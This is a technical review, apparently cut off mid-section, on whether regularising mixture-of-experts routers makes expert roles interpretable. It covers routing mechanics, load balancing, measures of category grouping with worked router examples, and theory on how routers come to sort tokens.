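# Does regularising mixture-of-experts routers for specialisation make expert roles easier to interpret?

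## How a mixture-of-experts model divides work, and what a clear expert role would be

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts. For each piece of input, a small learned function called the router chooses a few experts to run. This design lets engineers add parameters without adding much computation per word, and it has become common in large language models. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

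Training divides work among a mixture-of-experts model's sub-networks, or "experts", in whatever way lowers the training loss. Nothing in the design guarantees that one expert will handle medicine, another Python and another French, as the name suggests, or that a person could identify each one's role by inspecting the model. Some researchers add penalties or constraints that make the experts differ more, but a sharper division is not necessarily easier to interpret. Researchers also disagree about how much anyone can learn from routing at all. In November 2026, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues) still described the nature of expert specialisation as controversial.

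### One token through a layer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents it and that every layer updates. The hidden state first reflects little more than the token itself, then picks up context through attention, which passes information between tokens. After attention, an ordinary ("dense") layer sends every hidden state through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with $N$ experts, usually feed-forward networks of identical shape, each with its own weights.

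The router is typically a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. The product $W_r x$ of this matrix and the hidden state $x$ is a list of scores, $s_1$ to $s_N$, one per expert. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \cdots + e^{s_N}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the $k$ experts with the highest values. If $\mathcal{T}$ is that set, and $E_i(x)$ is what expert $i$ computes from the hidden state, the layer's output is a weighted sum:

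$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

The model adds $y$ to the hidden state and moves on to the next layer.

Suppose the token "cell" in a biology text has a hidden state of only two numbers, (1, 2). The layer has four experts, whose rows in the router matrix are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0.5, −0.2) and (1, −1). Their scores are 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, which the softmax turns into 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. With $k = 2$, only experts 1 and 2 process the token, and the output is 0.64 times the result of expert 1 plus 0.23 times the result of expert 2. (Many models rescale the two weights to sum to one, here 0.73 and 0.27.) The router scores the next token, "divides", separately and may well send it to experts 3 and 4, although it belongs to the same sentence on the same topic.

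Real layers are much bigger. The small test model that Falke and colleagues train has hidden states of 2,048 numbers and sends each token to 4 of 32 experts. Every layer also has its own router and experts, so expert 3 in one layer has no built-in connection to expert 3 in the next. Any role therefore belongs to an expert in a particular layer.

Expert size also affects what a "role" could be. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, point out that choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four smaller ones and choosing 8 out of 64 keeps the computation the same but allows more than four billion combinations. Dai and colleagues wanted this flexibility so that each small expert could hold more focused knowledge. With so many combinations, a kind of input could also have a distinctive set of experts even if no single expert in the set is distinctive.

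### Collapse, balance and shared experts

A router trained without a balancing penalty tends to use only a few of its experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), which scaled the sparse layer up to thousands of experts, describes how this imbalance reinforces itself. An expert that receives more tokens early on trains faster and becomes more useful, so the router selects it even more. In the paper's test of a language model with 256 experts and no balancing penalty, the busiest expert carried 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity (a measure of prediction error on unseen text, where lower is better) was 39.8. In all five settings tested with a penalty, perplexity fell to about 35.6 and the busiest expert carried at most 1.47 times the average load.

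Dai and colleagues explain that this does harm in two ways. Rarely selected experts never train properly, which wastes their parameters. And because a large model's experts sit on different devices, one overloaded device can hold up all the others.

The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, an extra training penalty on uneven use. In the version that Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, made standard, each token goes to one expert and the penalty is

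$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \cdot N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Under perfectly even use every $f_i$ and $P_i$ equals $1/N$, so the sum is $1/N$, and the factor $N$ brings it to 1 however many experts the layer has. If a four-expert router put every token on one expert with full confidence, the same quantity would be 4. The share $f_i$ comes from a hard choice and passes no gradient back to the router. The gradient flows through $P_i$, and $f_i$ acts as its weight, so training pushes probability away from the busiest experts hardest. Fedus and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without getting in the way of the main objective.

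This loss controls how many tokens an expert gets, not which ones. Its effect on specialisation depends on the balancing scope, which is the set of tokens over which it evens out expert use. If the scope is a single sequence, such as a German encyclopaedia article, the penalty pushes the router to spread German over all the experts. It does the same with Korean when the sequence is a Korean article. Falke and colleagues note that this is a problem in practice, because many public training frameworks balance by default over the tokens on one device, which in large training runs are often a single sequence. The standard way to prevent collapse can therefore work directly against a division by topic or language.

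Some models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router. Dai and colleagues added them to their design because very different tokens need some of the same common knowledge, and without shared experts, several routed experts each learn their own copy of it. A shared expert takes over this common knowledge and leaves the routed experts freer to differ. However, a shared expert has no routing pattern for an analyst to study. Statistics about where legal text is routed, for example, will not show what the shared expert contributes to processing it.

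### The hope of a readable network

Mixtures of experts predate today's language models by decades. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, wanted to reduce the interference that occurs when a single network learns several subtasks and training on one disturbs the weights that serve another. In their system, several small networks competed for each training case under a "gating network", the ancestor of the router. One test was to tell four vowels apart from two measured frequencies, in recordings of 75 speakers. The vowels formed two easily confused pairs, and some experts learned one pair while others learned the other. Jacobs and colleagues could draw the whole division of labour on a graph. The mixtures also reached the target error in about half as many passes through the data as ordinary networks, with the same final accuracy.

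Interpretability was part of the appeal of mixture-of-experts models from the start. In *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, Jacobs and Jordan noted that methods that fit each region of the input separately tend to give representations people can interpret. They presented their architecture as a way to combine the strengths of these methods and of a single all-purpose network. In their demonstration, a simulated retina showed one of nine objects in one of nine places, and the system had to report either what the object was or where it was. In every run, a multi-layer expert learned the "what" task, and the single-layer expert learned the "where" task, which was simpler and suited it.

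The experimental setups help explain why these divisions were so clean. In the retina task, the gating network received only a label for the current task, so it could hardly have divided the work any other way. The vowel data had two dimensions and four classes, and each expert could draw only a straight boundary. Most of the experts also dropped out, leaving only two or three with any effective share of the work, which would count as collapse in a modern model. Nowlan and Hinton, in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, found on another vowel task that the division depended strongly on the gating network's input. In a language model, that input is the hidden state, which consists of thousands of numbers whose meanings nobody chose.

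Shazeer and colleagues reported that the experts in their translation model became highly specialised by syntax, meaning or both. They printed the contexts for three of the 2,048 experts in one layer. One responded to the article "a" in verb phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central" or "taken a leading". Another looks like an expert for speed ("rapidly", "swiftly", "quick"), though its list also contains "static" and "recurrent". These examples are striking, but each list shows only the ten inputs with the highest router weight. The lists don't show what else those three experts processed, or what the other 2,045 did.

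### Training for specialisation

A specialisation regulariser is any added loss or routing constraint that aims to give experts distinct or cohesive sets of inputs. The main kinds are these:

- Penalties on overlap make it costly for experts to respond alike, as when Rizhen Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, penalise similarity between the internal activations of experts that process the same token.
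- Losses that sharpen or cluster routing reward decisive and repeatable choices, for instance by favouring strong pairings between an expert in one layer and an expert in the next, which is the second loss that Rizhen Hu and colleagues propose.
- Looser balancing weakens the load-balancing loss, or widens its scope from one sequence to a large mixed batch, so that similar tokens can gather in the same few experts.
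- Constraints by document or domain restrict which experts a text may use, either through domains that people define in advance or, as Ryan Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) do in *EMO*, by making all tokens of a document choose from one shared pool of experts.

Most of this work aims mainly to improve performance and efficiency, not interpretability. Rizhen Hu and colleagues judge their losses by perplexity, task accuracy, inference speed and measures of how distinct the experts are. Ryan Wang and colleagues want models to run in less memory by loading only the experts that a given domain needs, and they mention more interpretable components as a possible later benefit. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Xi Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the reason developers monitor specialisation during training as "primarily practical rather than interpretive". Developers want to catch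 experts that have become near-copies of one another and so waste capacity. A model without such copies can still be hard to interpret, because two experts may respond differently to every token they share while each handles an arbitrary mix of text.

### Three claims about an expert

The claim that an expert "specialises in code" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

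The statement that experts have clear roles may be about grouping, meaning that the router treats inputs of one category alike and inputs of other categories differently. A category is a label that inputs have independently of the model, such as topic, language or token type. Researchers can check grouping by counting tokens. For example, routing purity is the share of an expert's tokens that comes from its most common category, averaged over experts.

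A clear role may instead be one that a person, or another model, can describe well enough to predict which tokens in new text will go to the expert. An expert can process mostly one kind of token and still not meet this standard. Imagine a million tokens, 100,000 of them code, and an expert that processes 5,000 of the code tokens and 500 others. About 91 per cent of its tokens are code, but a reader who knows only that "this expert handles code" will expect it to process all 100,000 code tokens, and will be right about one time in twenty. The reader also needs to know which code tokens go to the expert, and the purity figure doesn't show that.

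An expert can also be easy to describe when its inputs don't share a topic. The expert for "a" in phrases about leadership has a fairly precise description, though such phrases appear in news, history and business writing. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) tests descriptions directly by giving a language model a written explanation of an expert and scoring how well the model predicts when the router selects that expert. The explanation may have to be a list if experts handle several unrelated, fine-grained kinds of input (the superposed specialisation hypothesis) rather than one coherent domain each (the domain specialisation hypothesis).

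The strongest reading is that the expert performs a computation on code that is particular to code. Routing data cannot establish this, however predictable the routing is. If an engineer copied the weights of expert 1 into every other expert in a layer and left the router alone, the layer would make the same routing choices for the same hidden states, with the same purity and the same successful descriptions, but all its experts would compute the same function. A related problem occurs in ordinary models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) observes that an expert's output may be close to zero even when the router selects it. The paper therefore looks for an expert's characteristic inputs using what the expert adds to the hidden state, rather than the router's weights.

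Changing an expert and measuring the effect gives better evidence of its role. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that suppressing an expert with a geographic label lowered the model's probability for geographic words by 23 per cent. This is evidence about what the expert computes, although the model's experts were unusually simple. Domain-specific computation can also occur in experts that are not specialised for one domain. Zhou and colleagues find neurons that matter mostly for one domain scattered across experts that serve several.

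An overlap penalty changes what experts compute, without using any categories, while looser balancing and document pools change where tokens go. None of these regularisers includes a term for whether a person could describe the result, so any gain in interpretability is a side effect that researchers have to test for separately.

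## How to measure whether routing groups inputs by category

Every test of category grouping compares the category a token comes from with the expert that processed it. Researchers score these pairs in several ways, and the same router can look specialised on one score and random on another.

Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. A researcher runs 400 tokens through it, 200 from code and 200 from medical text, and each expert receives 100. Here is how three possible routers might split them (code tokens first, medical tokens second):

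| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router A | 60 / 40 | 55 / 45 | 45 / 55 | 40 / 60 |
| Router B | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 | 10 / 90 |
| Router C | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

Router A separates inputs slightly by topic. Router B separates them by topic with some overlap between experts. Router C sorts by token type, not by topic: punctuation goes to expert 1, numbers to expert 2, function words such as "the" and "of" to expert 3, and content words to expert 4. Half of the tokens of each type come from code.

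### Purity and mutual information

Routing purity, the average share of an expert's tokens that belongs to its commonest category, comes from the MoE Routing Testbed, the small-scale setup in which Falke and colleagues compare routing methods. If expert $i$ processes $n_i$ tokens, of which $n_{ic}$ belong to category $c$, then for $N$ experts

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_c n_{ic}}{n_i}$$

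Router A scores (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.60) / 4 = 0.575, router B scores 0.90 and router C scores 0.50.

The score is calculated over tokens, and a router that ignores topic scores 0.5 when there are two equally common topics. The most common of eight categories always makes up at least an eighth of an expert's tokens, so the minimum score in Falke and colleagues' setup of 32 experts and eight languages is 0.125. They give the minimum as one divided by the number of experts, which would be about 0.03. The average also gives every expert equal weight, so an expert that received only three tokens, all of them code, raises the score as much as one that received many tokens, all of them code.

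Mutual information measures how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the category:

$$I(C;E) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i} p(c,i)\,\log_2\frac{p(c,i)}{p(c)\,p(i)}$$

Here $p(c,i)$ is the share of all tokens that belong to category $c$ and go to expert $i$, while $p(c)$ and $p(i)$ are the overall shares of the category and the expert. The unit is again the token, and the chance value is 0. In the example, the two topics are equally likely, so without the routing a token's topic has 1 bit of uncertainty. Under router B, knowing the expert makes the odds 90/10 and reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. Under router A, the gain is only 0.018 bits, less than 2 per cent of the original uncertainty, even though the purity is 0.575.

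Router C's expert choices give 0 bits of information about topic, but the router is fully specialised by token type. If the researcher labels the same 400 tokens by type instead, purity is 1.0 and mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum for four equally common types. A chance-level score therefore rules out specialisation only for the labels the researcher tested.

Raw mutual information depends on how many categories there are, so researchers often normalise it. One common version divides by the mean of two entropies:

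$$\text{NMI} = \frac{I(C;E)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(C)+H(E)\right]}$$

The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty in one label, $H(C) = -\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, and likewise for experts. This version of the score cannot reach 1 when a layer has more experts than there are categories and uses them evenly. Suppose a fourth router sorts perfectly, with code going only to experts 1 and 2 and medicine only to experts 3 and 4. The mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two categories. $H(C)$ is 1 bit and $H(E)$ is 2 bits, so their average is 1.5 and the score is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With 128 equally used experts and the same two categories, perfect sorting would score only 0.25.

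Dividing by $H(C)$ alone removes this penalty, and perfect sorting then scores 1. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), a study of carrying training settings over to larger mixture-of-experts models, reports mutual information as a fraction of an entropy in this way. Normalised mutual information is not always measured against categories. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports values of about 0.51 between experts and token identity, which are not comparable with scores for topic.

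### Comparing one category with another

The other approach describes each category by where its tokens go. Under router B, code has the distribution (0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05) over the four experts, and medicine has the reverse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such distributions $P$ and $Q$ are, by comparing each with their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

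The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the average expert use of two categories. It is 0, the chance value, when the categories use the experts identically, and 1 bit when they share no experts. For two equally large categories it equals the mutual information, so routers A and B again score 0.018 and 0.53. The two measures differ when category sizes differ, because mutual information gives the larger category more weight and the divergence weights both equally.

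Published values use different scales. Some papers use natural logarithms, which make the maximum 0.69 nats instead of 1 bit. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Gopinath, Raghul and Thenmozhi, 2026) reports the square root, which has better mathematical properties as a distance but makes weak effects look bigger. For example, router A's 0.018 becomes 0.13.

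In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead average the router's probabilities over each sequence, measure how far the result diverges from that of the sequence's English translation, and then average these divergences. They also divide by their estimate of the largest divergence possible between two distributions this peaked, which is $\log N$ minus the average of the two entropies. They have a sound reason for this, since routing becomes more peaked with depth and this would otherwise obscure other differences between layers. But the correction removes most of the information about strength. Applied to the category averages in the example, it gives both router A and router B a score of 1, because each router's two distributions are as far apart as distributions that peaked can be.

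Yan Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, use two further measures in their CommitteeAudit framework. One is Jaccard overlap. For each category, list the $k$ most-used experts, then divide the number of experts on both lists by the number on either:

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}$$

This measure averages expert use within each category and keeps only the ranking of experts, so it discards how much more one expert is used than another. Under router A, the two most-used experts are 1 and 2 for code and 3 and 4 for medicine. The overlap is therefore 0, the same as under router B, so a 55/45 split counts as complete separation.

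Jaccard overlap also has two chance values. If the categories' expert rankings are unrelated, the right comparison is the overlap between two random sets, which is about 0.07 for sets of 8 experts drawn from 64. If the router ignores category but uses some experts more than others, the overlap is close to 1. A high value therefore means that categories share their busiest experts, but their use of the other experts may still differ a great deal. Some papers instead report the share of one list that also appears on the other, which is $k/N$ on average for random lists of $k$ experts out of $N$.

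The silhouette score, the framework's other measure, takes individual routing vectors, here one per prompt. For each vector, $a$ is the average distance to the other vectors in its own category and $b$ is the average distance to those in the nearest other category:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a category is the mean of $s$ over its vectors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The score expected by chance is about 0, or slightly below when there are many categories, because $b$ is always computed from the nearest one. In the example, each token's vector has a 1 for its chosen expert and 0 elsewhere, so two tokens are at cosine distance 0 if they share an expert and 1 if they don't. Even perfect topic sorting scores only 0.50, because two code tokens go to different code experts about half the time.

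| Router and labels | Purity | Mutual information (bits) | Divided by mean entropy | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, by topic | 0.575 | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B, by topic | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| C, by topic | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| C, by token type | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect topic sorting | 1.00 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

### The vocabulary of an expert

Vocabulary entropy needs no category labels. It takes one expert at a time and asks how widely its tokens spread over the model's vocabulary of $V$ possible tokens:

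$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log V}\sum_{v} p(v \mid i)\,\log p(v \mid i)$$

where $p(v \mid i)$ is the share of expert $i$'s tokens that are the vocabulary item $v$. A value of 0 means that the expert only ever processes one item. The chance value is the entropy of the layer's whole token mix, which is well below 1 because a few words make up much of any text.

Low vocabulary entropy is evidence of grouping by token identity, but the measure can miss broader groups. In router C, the punctuation expert would score very low and the content-word expert high, though both have perfectly clean roles. Entropy also falls when an expert receives few tokens, whatever they are. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an expert that received 100 random tokens could not score above 0.44, because 100 tokens contain at most 100 different items.

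### What a router scores without having learned anything

The chance values above assume unlimited data, but a finite sample always shows some apparent grouping by chance. Randomly shuffling the topic labels of the 400 tokens would give an average purity of about 0.535 instead of 0.5, and average mutual information of about 0.005 bits instead of 0. Router A is above both, but not by a wide margin.

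Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, compared encyclopaedia text with code in a Qwen model that has 256 experts per layer, using 500,000 tokens of each. The average divergence was 0.258 nats (0.37 bits), which puts this model between routers A and B and closer to B. They estimated the noise floor by resampling within a single domain, which gave 0.00003 nats, so the difference between domains is not noise. The domains' lists of 64 most-used experts overlapped by 16.4 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random lists.

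Herbst and colleagues compute the divergence between each expert's tokens and the layer's overall mix. They compare this with the divergence for a simulated expert that draws the same number of tokens at random from that mix, so a rarely used expert doesn't appear specialised merely because its sample is small.

Ruling out luck still does not show that the router learned the grouping. Gopinath and colleagues trained a small English and German model with eight experts per layer. They tested whether its routing distinguished tokens chosen to probe word knowledge, grammar and sentence structure. In the layer with the strongest effect, mutual information was:

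- 0.0003 on average with shuffled labels
- about 0.002 with random routing
- 0.027 with a router that never received any training
- 0.115 with the trained router.

The untrained router reached about a quarter of the trained value. Xi Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The router is a matrix, so tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores whatever numbers the matrix contains. If the rest of the model represents nouns alike, even a random router will tend to send them to the same experts. An untrained router is therefore the stricter baseline for any claim about learned roles.

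The maximum possible score also matters when interpreting mutual information. *Elastic MoE* (2025), which trains models to work with varying numbers of active experts, reports that mutual information between experts and three task domains (mathematics, common sense and code) rose by a third, from 0.047 to 0.063. The maximum for three equally common domains is 1.58 bits (1.10 nats), so the higher score is still at most 6 per cent of the maximum.

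### Choices that change the verdict

Labels can have the wrong subject, as with Router C, but how finely they divide the inputs also matters. Splitting "medicine" into cardiology, oncology and so on lowers purity or leaves it unchanged, because an expert's most common category shrinks or stays the same. The same split raises mutual information or leaves it unchanged. Herbst and colleagues group the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and find that late-layer experts look much more specialised at the finest setting, judged by the tokens they promote. They conclude that experts have narrow tasks instead of broad domains. The result is consistent with that conclusion, but part of the rise is arithmetic, because finer groups reveal more divergence between almost any two distributions. A random baseline corrects for small samples but not for this effect.

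Pooling results across categories can hide which category an effect comes from. In the bilingual experiment, the model that saw mixed English and German from the start reached a mutual information of 0.26, compared with 0.115 for the model that learned English first. When Gopinath and colleagues separated the languages, they found that the higher figure came mainly from one language with one random seed and from the other language with another seed.

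The score can depend on which layer is measured. The same bilingual model scored 0.115 in one layer and 0.021 in the last. The layer that shows the strongest grouping can also depend on the type of category. Bandarkar and colleagues find that routing differs most between languages in the first and last layers, while languages share experts in the middle layers. For domains (medicine or mathematics against general text), they find the opposite pattern, though a weaker one. A researcher who examined only the middle layers would conclude that the model groups by domain and hardly at all by language. Averaging over layers would obscure both patterns.

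A researcher can count the experts that ran or average the router's probabilities for all experts. These measures can differ greatly in a large layer. Chen and Yao find that the 8 chosen experts out of 256 hold only 18 per cent of the probability between them, so the other 82 per cent belongs to experts that did nothing for the token. If router B always gave its experts nearly equal probabilities, with 0.28 for the one it picks and 0.24 for each of the others, the counts would stay the same. The divergence between topics would still be 0.53 bits when computed from the counts, but less than a thousandth of a bit when computed from the probabilities.

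Bandarkar and colleagues prefer probabilities for comparing sequences because counts vary more and average less smoothly. They switch to counts to identify which experts serve a language or task. Counts are better evidence of what an expert does, because an expert that did not run had no role.

Falke and colleagues compute purity only on tokens that a separate classifier can confidently assign to one language. These are about half of all tokens, and they exclude most digits, punctuation and names. This is a reasonable way to test whether a router can separate languages when the tokens are clearly identifiable, but the resulting purity covers only some of the tokens an expert processes.

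The result can also depend on which tokens are measured. Yan Wang and colleagues read the routing at the last token of each exam question and find that subjects share most of their top experts. But multiple-choice prompts often end in fixed formatting, and Bandarkar and colleagues reject last-token readings because routing varies so much with token type and position. In *DBES*, Jing Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) record every token that a model generates when answering questions from several fields. They describe closely related Qwen3 models as modular, with high isolation between domains. *DBES* also uses different measures and questions from Yan Wang and colleagues, so the choice of tokens may not fully explain the difference in their findings. Using generated text also makes models harder to compare, because each model writes different answers, which mixes differences in routing with differences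 in the text.

**Uneven categories.** Suppose 360 of the 400 tokens were medical and 40 were code. A router that ignored topic would have a purity of 0.90, the same as router B. The usual correction is to divide a category's share of an expert's tokens by its share of the whole corpus:

$$\text{preference} = \frac{p(c \mid i)}{p(c)}$$

The preference expected by chance is now 1 for every category. In this corpus, an expert whose inputs are 30 per cent code has a preference of 3 for code, although it would count as a medical expert under purity. Lasy and colleagues find that experts receive text from the subsets of the Pile, a large mixed text collection, in roughly the same proportions as the corpus. By this measure, most experts in their models have no strong preference for any of these broad subsets.

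### Decisive routing is not category grouping

Papers on specialisation often report how decisive the router is, using the entropy of its probabilities for a single token:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i(x)\log_2 p_i(x)$$

Low entropy means that the router puts nearly all its probability on a few experts, but it doesn't show which tokens are grouped together. For example, a router could divide the number of letters in each word by four, use the remainder to pick an expert, and give that expert all the probability. Its entropy would be zero, but its experts would be useless for identifying a word's topic.

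The letter-counting router would also do well on some measures labelled "specialisation". *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) uses the mutual information between token and expert as a proxy for specialisation, and proves that, when experts have equal load, this quantity grows as routing becomes more decisive. The letter-counting router would come close to the maximum. Rizhen Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training already pushes towards decisive routing, because the router shifts probability to an expert as soon as that expert predicts a token slightly better than the others. The tokens that end up with the same expert through this process need not have anything in common.

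A more decisive router can have experts with broader vocabularies. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained matched models with a standard linear router and with one that scores tokens by their cosine similarity to a learned vector for each expert. The linear router was more decisive, with a normalised entropy of 0.71 against 0.87 for the cosine router, but its experts had slightly broader vocabularies, with an entropy of 0.37 against 0.33.

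Low overlap between experts has the same weakness. Routers A, B and C all have zero overlap, since no two experts process the same token, yet their purity by topic ranges from 0.50 to 0.90. Low similarity between what experts compute is even less direct evidence of grouping by category, because it doesn't concern which inputs the experts receive.

Concentration within one category can also mislead, because a router may favour the same experts for every category. Jing Wang and colleagues measure how far a domain's use of experts departs from an even spread, and call this routing specialisation. Suppose a router sends 70 per cent of all tokens to expert 1 and 10 per cent to each of the others, regardless of topic. Code departs from an even spread by 0.64 bits, more than the 0.53 bits under router B, but medicine departs by the same amount and uses the same experts. The *DBES* benchmark therefore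 adds a separate measure of isolation between domains. Zhou and colleagues face the same ambiguity when they measure how each domain's specialised neurons are spread over experts. They resolve it with a preference ratio, which works because no expert can have an above-average share of every domain.

Finally, a router can use its experts evenly however much or little it groups inputs by category. All three routers in the example are perfectly balanced. *Let's Scale Step by Step* and Chen and Yao both find real models in which total load is fairly even across experts, although inputs from different domains clearly tend to go to different experts.

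## Theory: what a router can be expected to sort by

A router gets no category labels in ordinary training, so any grouping it develops has to come from how well each expert predicts each token and from which hidden states lie close together. The theoretical case for specialisation regularisers rests mainly on the experts' predictions, while the main doubts about whether people can interpret the resulting groups come from the hidden states.

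### A small advantage that grows

Rizhen Hu and colleagues support their two losses with theorems about a feedback loop. An expert that is slightly better at some tokens receives more of them, and training on them makes it even better at them.

Let $\ell_i$ be the prediction loss on a token if expert $i$ handled it alone, and let $L = \sum_i p_i \ell_i$ be the average of these losses, weighted by the router's probabilities. The derivative of $L$ with respect to an expert's score is

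$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i\,(\ell_i - L)$$

This is negative for any expert that beats the weighted average, so gradient descent raises that expert's score. Suppose two experts have losses of 2.0 and 2.2 and the router gives each a probability of one half. Then $L$ is 2.1, the derivatives are −0.05 and +0.05, and probability moves towards the better expert. (A real layer averages the experts' outputs, not their losses, so $L$ is already a simplification.)

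Their Theorem C.1 assumes that almost every token has a single best expert, that this expert leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$ on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of tokens, and that the experts' losses hold still while the router updates. Then the share of tokens whose best expert gets a probability of at least $1-\delta$ is no lower than

$$1 - \varepsilon - \frac{G}{\gamma\,\delta}$$

where $G$ is the average amount by which $L$ exceeds the best expert's loss. Take a lead of 0.2 on 95 per cent of tokens, and $\delta = 0.2$. If $G$ is 0.01, at least 70 per cent of tokens give their best expert a probability of 0.8 or more. If $G$ is 0.04, the bound drops below zero and is useless. But a small $G$ already means that the router puts most of its weight on good experts, so this part of the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion. Rizhen Hu and colleagues argue informally that $G$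 tends to shrink during training. The derivative is the more solid result.

Theorem C.4 covers the other half of the loop. It divides all tokens into "advantage regions", one per expert, each containing the tokens on which that expert currently does best. An expert's "purity" is the share of its training weight that comes from its own region. The theorem assumes:

- purity of at least $1-\eta$
- a phase of training that lowers the expert's average loss, over the tokens it receives, by $\Delta$
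- losses that always lie between 0 and $B$.

If $\Delta$ is larger than $\eta B$, the expert's loss on its own region must fall by at least $\Delta - \eta B$, because tokens from outside the region can contribute at most $\eta B$ to the improvement.

This condition is quite demanding. Guessing uniformly among 32,000 vocabulary items gives a loss of about 10 nats, so we can set $B = 10$. With 95 per cent purity, the expert must improve by more than 0.5 nats in one phase, which cuts its perplexity by about 40 per cent or more. That is plausible early in training but much less so later. The theorem also doesn't show that the expert's lead grows, because other experts may improve on the same tokens. They probably improve less, since they receive few of those tokens.

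Unlike routing purity, this "purity" measures whether an expert gets the tokens it is good at, and those tokens need not share a category people would recognise. An expert that was best at Spanish verbs and closing brackets, and received nothing else, would have a purity of 1. The loop would strengthen that combination as readily as a single topic such as medicine.

The same paper also proves that specialisation is compatible with balanced load. In the proof, Rizhen Hu and colleagues pick any direction in the space of hidden states, order the tokens along it and divide them into equal consecutive groups, one per expert. Every expert gets a connected region and exactly its share of tokens, whether or not the direction means anything to a person.

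The overlap penalty helps create the loop's initial advantages. When two experts process the same token, the updates to their output matrices have the same cosine similarity as their internal activations. Penalising similar activations therefore makes the experts learn different things from that token. The theorems apply only loosely, though, because they describe a layer that, once trained, uses one expert per token, while the penalty compares pairs of active experts and has no effect when only one runs.

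The second loss, which favours strong pairings between experts in adjacent layers, has its own theorem, which bounds how far a layer's routing can depart from an ideal assignment of tokens to experts. Suppose such an assignment exists, layer 8 departs from it on 10 per cent of tokens, and layers 7 and 8 disagree on 15 per cent once their experts are matched up. Then layer 7 departs from the ideal on at most 25 per cent, the sum of the two rates. The theorem holds however the ideal assignment groups tokens.

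### When a router finds real groups

Other theoretical work is more encouraging because it starts with groups that exist in the data. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs drawn from several clusters, each scattered around its own centre and with its own function to learn. The clusters also share a function whose weights cancel out across them, so they pull a single network in conflicting directions. The paper proves that an ordinary network fails to detect the clusters and that a mixture of experts succeeds. Some neurons in each expert first weakly learn one cluster's function. The router's gradient then reflects these differences between experts and turns the router's weight rows towards the cluster centres.

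The proof assumes that the experts and the router are trained in separate phases and that the experts are reset in between. Language models are not trained this way. The proof's conditions on the data are more informative. The cluster centres must be far enough apart for a linear router to distinguish them, and each cluster must need a different computation. Python and French plausibly meet both conditions. Cardiology and oncology may be easy to tell apart, but they less obviously need different computations.

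Whether the experts are linear also matters. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (2022) studies a classification task that a mixture of linear experts could represent perfectly. After training, non-linear experts had recovered the clusters in the data, but linear experts had not.

### Router and expert weights share a history

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, examine how one token changes the weights. If the router sends hidden state $x$ to expert $i$, the gradients for that expert's row in the router matrix and for each row of its input matrices are all multiples of $x$, with different multipliers. Over many tokens, the router row and the expert's input weights both become weighted sums of the hidden states that the expert has processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

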